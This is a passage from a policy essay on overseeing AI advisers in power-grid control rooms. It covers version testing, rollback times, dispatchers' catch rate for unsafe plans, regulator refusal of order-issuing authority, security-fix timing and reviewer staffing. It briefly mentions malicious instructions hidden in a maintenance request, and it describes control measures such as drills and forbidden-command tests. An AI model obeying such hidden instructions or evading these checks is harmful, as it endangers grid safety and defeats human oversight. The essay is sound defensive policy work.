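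The inventories also show that a neighbouring operator uses the same adviser. The reliability coordinator asks the two operators to switch versions a month apart, so that they don't both start with an unfamiliar one on the same day.

The operator then runs both versions on 2,000 stored cases:

| Type of case | Cases | Old version wrong | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned work with no unexpected outages | 1,900 | 38 (2.0%) | 14 (0.7%) |
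| Work after an unplanned line fault | 100 | 2 (2.0%) | 10 (10.0%) |
| All | 2,000 | 40 (2.0%) | 24 (1.2%) |

The new version looks better overall, but after a fault it makes five times as many errors as the old one. It introduced nine errors in those cases and fixed one. If the two versions were equally good after a fault, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time. The operator decides to let the new version advise on planned work if it passes the rest of the review, but to require the software to hide the new version's advice after an unplanned fault.

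The full review, including a trial with dispatchers, takes 26 weeks, but the vendor will retire the old version in 13. A withdrawal drill has shown that the five engineers can each prepare ten plans a day by hand, which leaves the control room ten plans a day short. Employing a sixth engineer for the 13-week gap would cost $50,000 if a year's employment costs $200,000. The operator could also pay the vendor to keep the old version running, and would compare the two prices.

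The rollback test shows that staff can switch the adviser off in one minute but need 40 minutes to restore the old version. That is longer than the half hour they have after losing a line, so in an emergency they have to switch the adviser off and work by hand. Once the vendor retires the old version, that will be the only option.

The new version passes the rest of the review and goes into use. In its first 13 weeks it produces 3,900 plans, and dispatchers reject and report 14 as unsafe. To estimate how many they missed, trainers plant ten unsafe plans in a simulator exercise, and the dispatchers catch seven. If they catch the same share in real work, there were about 20 unsafe plans, and about six got through. A sample of ten gives only a rough catch rate, but engineers now have reason to recheck the approved plans for any that left the network unable to survive another fault.

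The vendor asks again for permission to issue orders. With that permission, all 20 unsafe plans could have gone straight to substations unless a separate check had blocked them. The regulator refuses, but says it will reconsider after the operator has added such a check and tested it on plans from at least ten separate line faults. If more unsafe plans get through before then, the regulator can order the operator to suspend the adviser. The drill has shown that a sixth engineer would be enough to replace it.

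### Would review delay security fixes?

Utilities have good evidence that prior approval can slow security work. Under the older cyber standards, a company whose equipment couldn't meet certain requirements had to request an exception. Companies told FERC that they needed approval again when they added equipment under an existing exception, even if the protective measures hadn't changed. FERC agreed that this could delay security improvements and let companies apply the exceptions without prior approval.

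But FERC also rejected the argument that audits would provide enough oversight. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria for the exceptions, require reports from companies that use them, and submit a yearly summary without company names. Regulators could treat small model changes the same way, because reporting a change afterward doesn't delay it.

An urgent fix should not wait for a full review. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each week of exploiting the flaw it repairs, and the fix has a 2% chance of containing a harmful fault, which a one-week test would find half the time. If both harms are equally serious, the test prevents about as much expected harm as the week's delay adds. A 26-week review would expose the operator to about a 23% chance of an attack to avoid a fault that had only a 2% chance of existing.

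A brief test still makes sense because it would have exposed the CrowdStrike fault within minutes. CIP-010-5 already lets utilities skip advance testing in exceptional circumstances.

A security fix is harder to handle when it changes the model itself. For example, a vendor might retrain an AI adviser to resist malicious instructions hidden in a maintenance request, and the new version might also start to ignore legitimate requests. The operator can install the new version the same day and limit its authority until the other tests are complete, or switch the adviser off. Both options work only if the control room can manage with less help, so an operator that has kept its fallback can accept security fixes faster.

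### Would regulators have the staff and access?

A shortage of specialists is a serious obstacle. Companies in NERC's survey ranked an insufficient cybersecurity workforce ninth among their risks, according to Texas RE, and regulators hire from the same small pool. If 140 control rooms each had five AI functions, and each function changed four times a year, they would make 2,800 changes a year. If 5% of those changes each needed a full review of 60 staff-days, the reviews would take 8,400 staff-days a year, which is the work of about 40 full-time reviewers.

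Much of that work would be repeated, because many control rooms would buy the same products. Suppose the 140 reviews concerned only 20 new model versions. Reviewers could test each version once, for 60 days, and spend ten more days at each control room on local procedures and staff. The total would fall to 2,600 days, or about 12 reviewers. But an error in the shared test would affect every control room that relied on it, so a second laboratory should repeat a few of the tests.

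Regulators would also need access. Vendors may refuse to hand over a model's weights, but most of the checks don't require them. A regulator can observe a withdrawal drill, time a rollback, try a forbidden command and compare two versions' answers to test cases that the vendor hasn't seen. It can't compare versions if the vendor won't keep the old one running or allow independent tests. In that case, the regulator could bar the product from acting and let it advise only where staff can check the advice without using the product.

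US law allows FERC to order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter by a set deadline. FERC did this for data centres in July 2026, giving NERC five and a half months. NERC had already begun work on that standard in March, so a standard for AI in operations would probably take longer.
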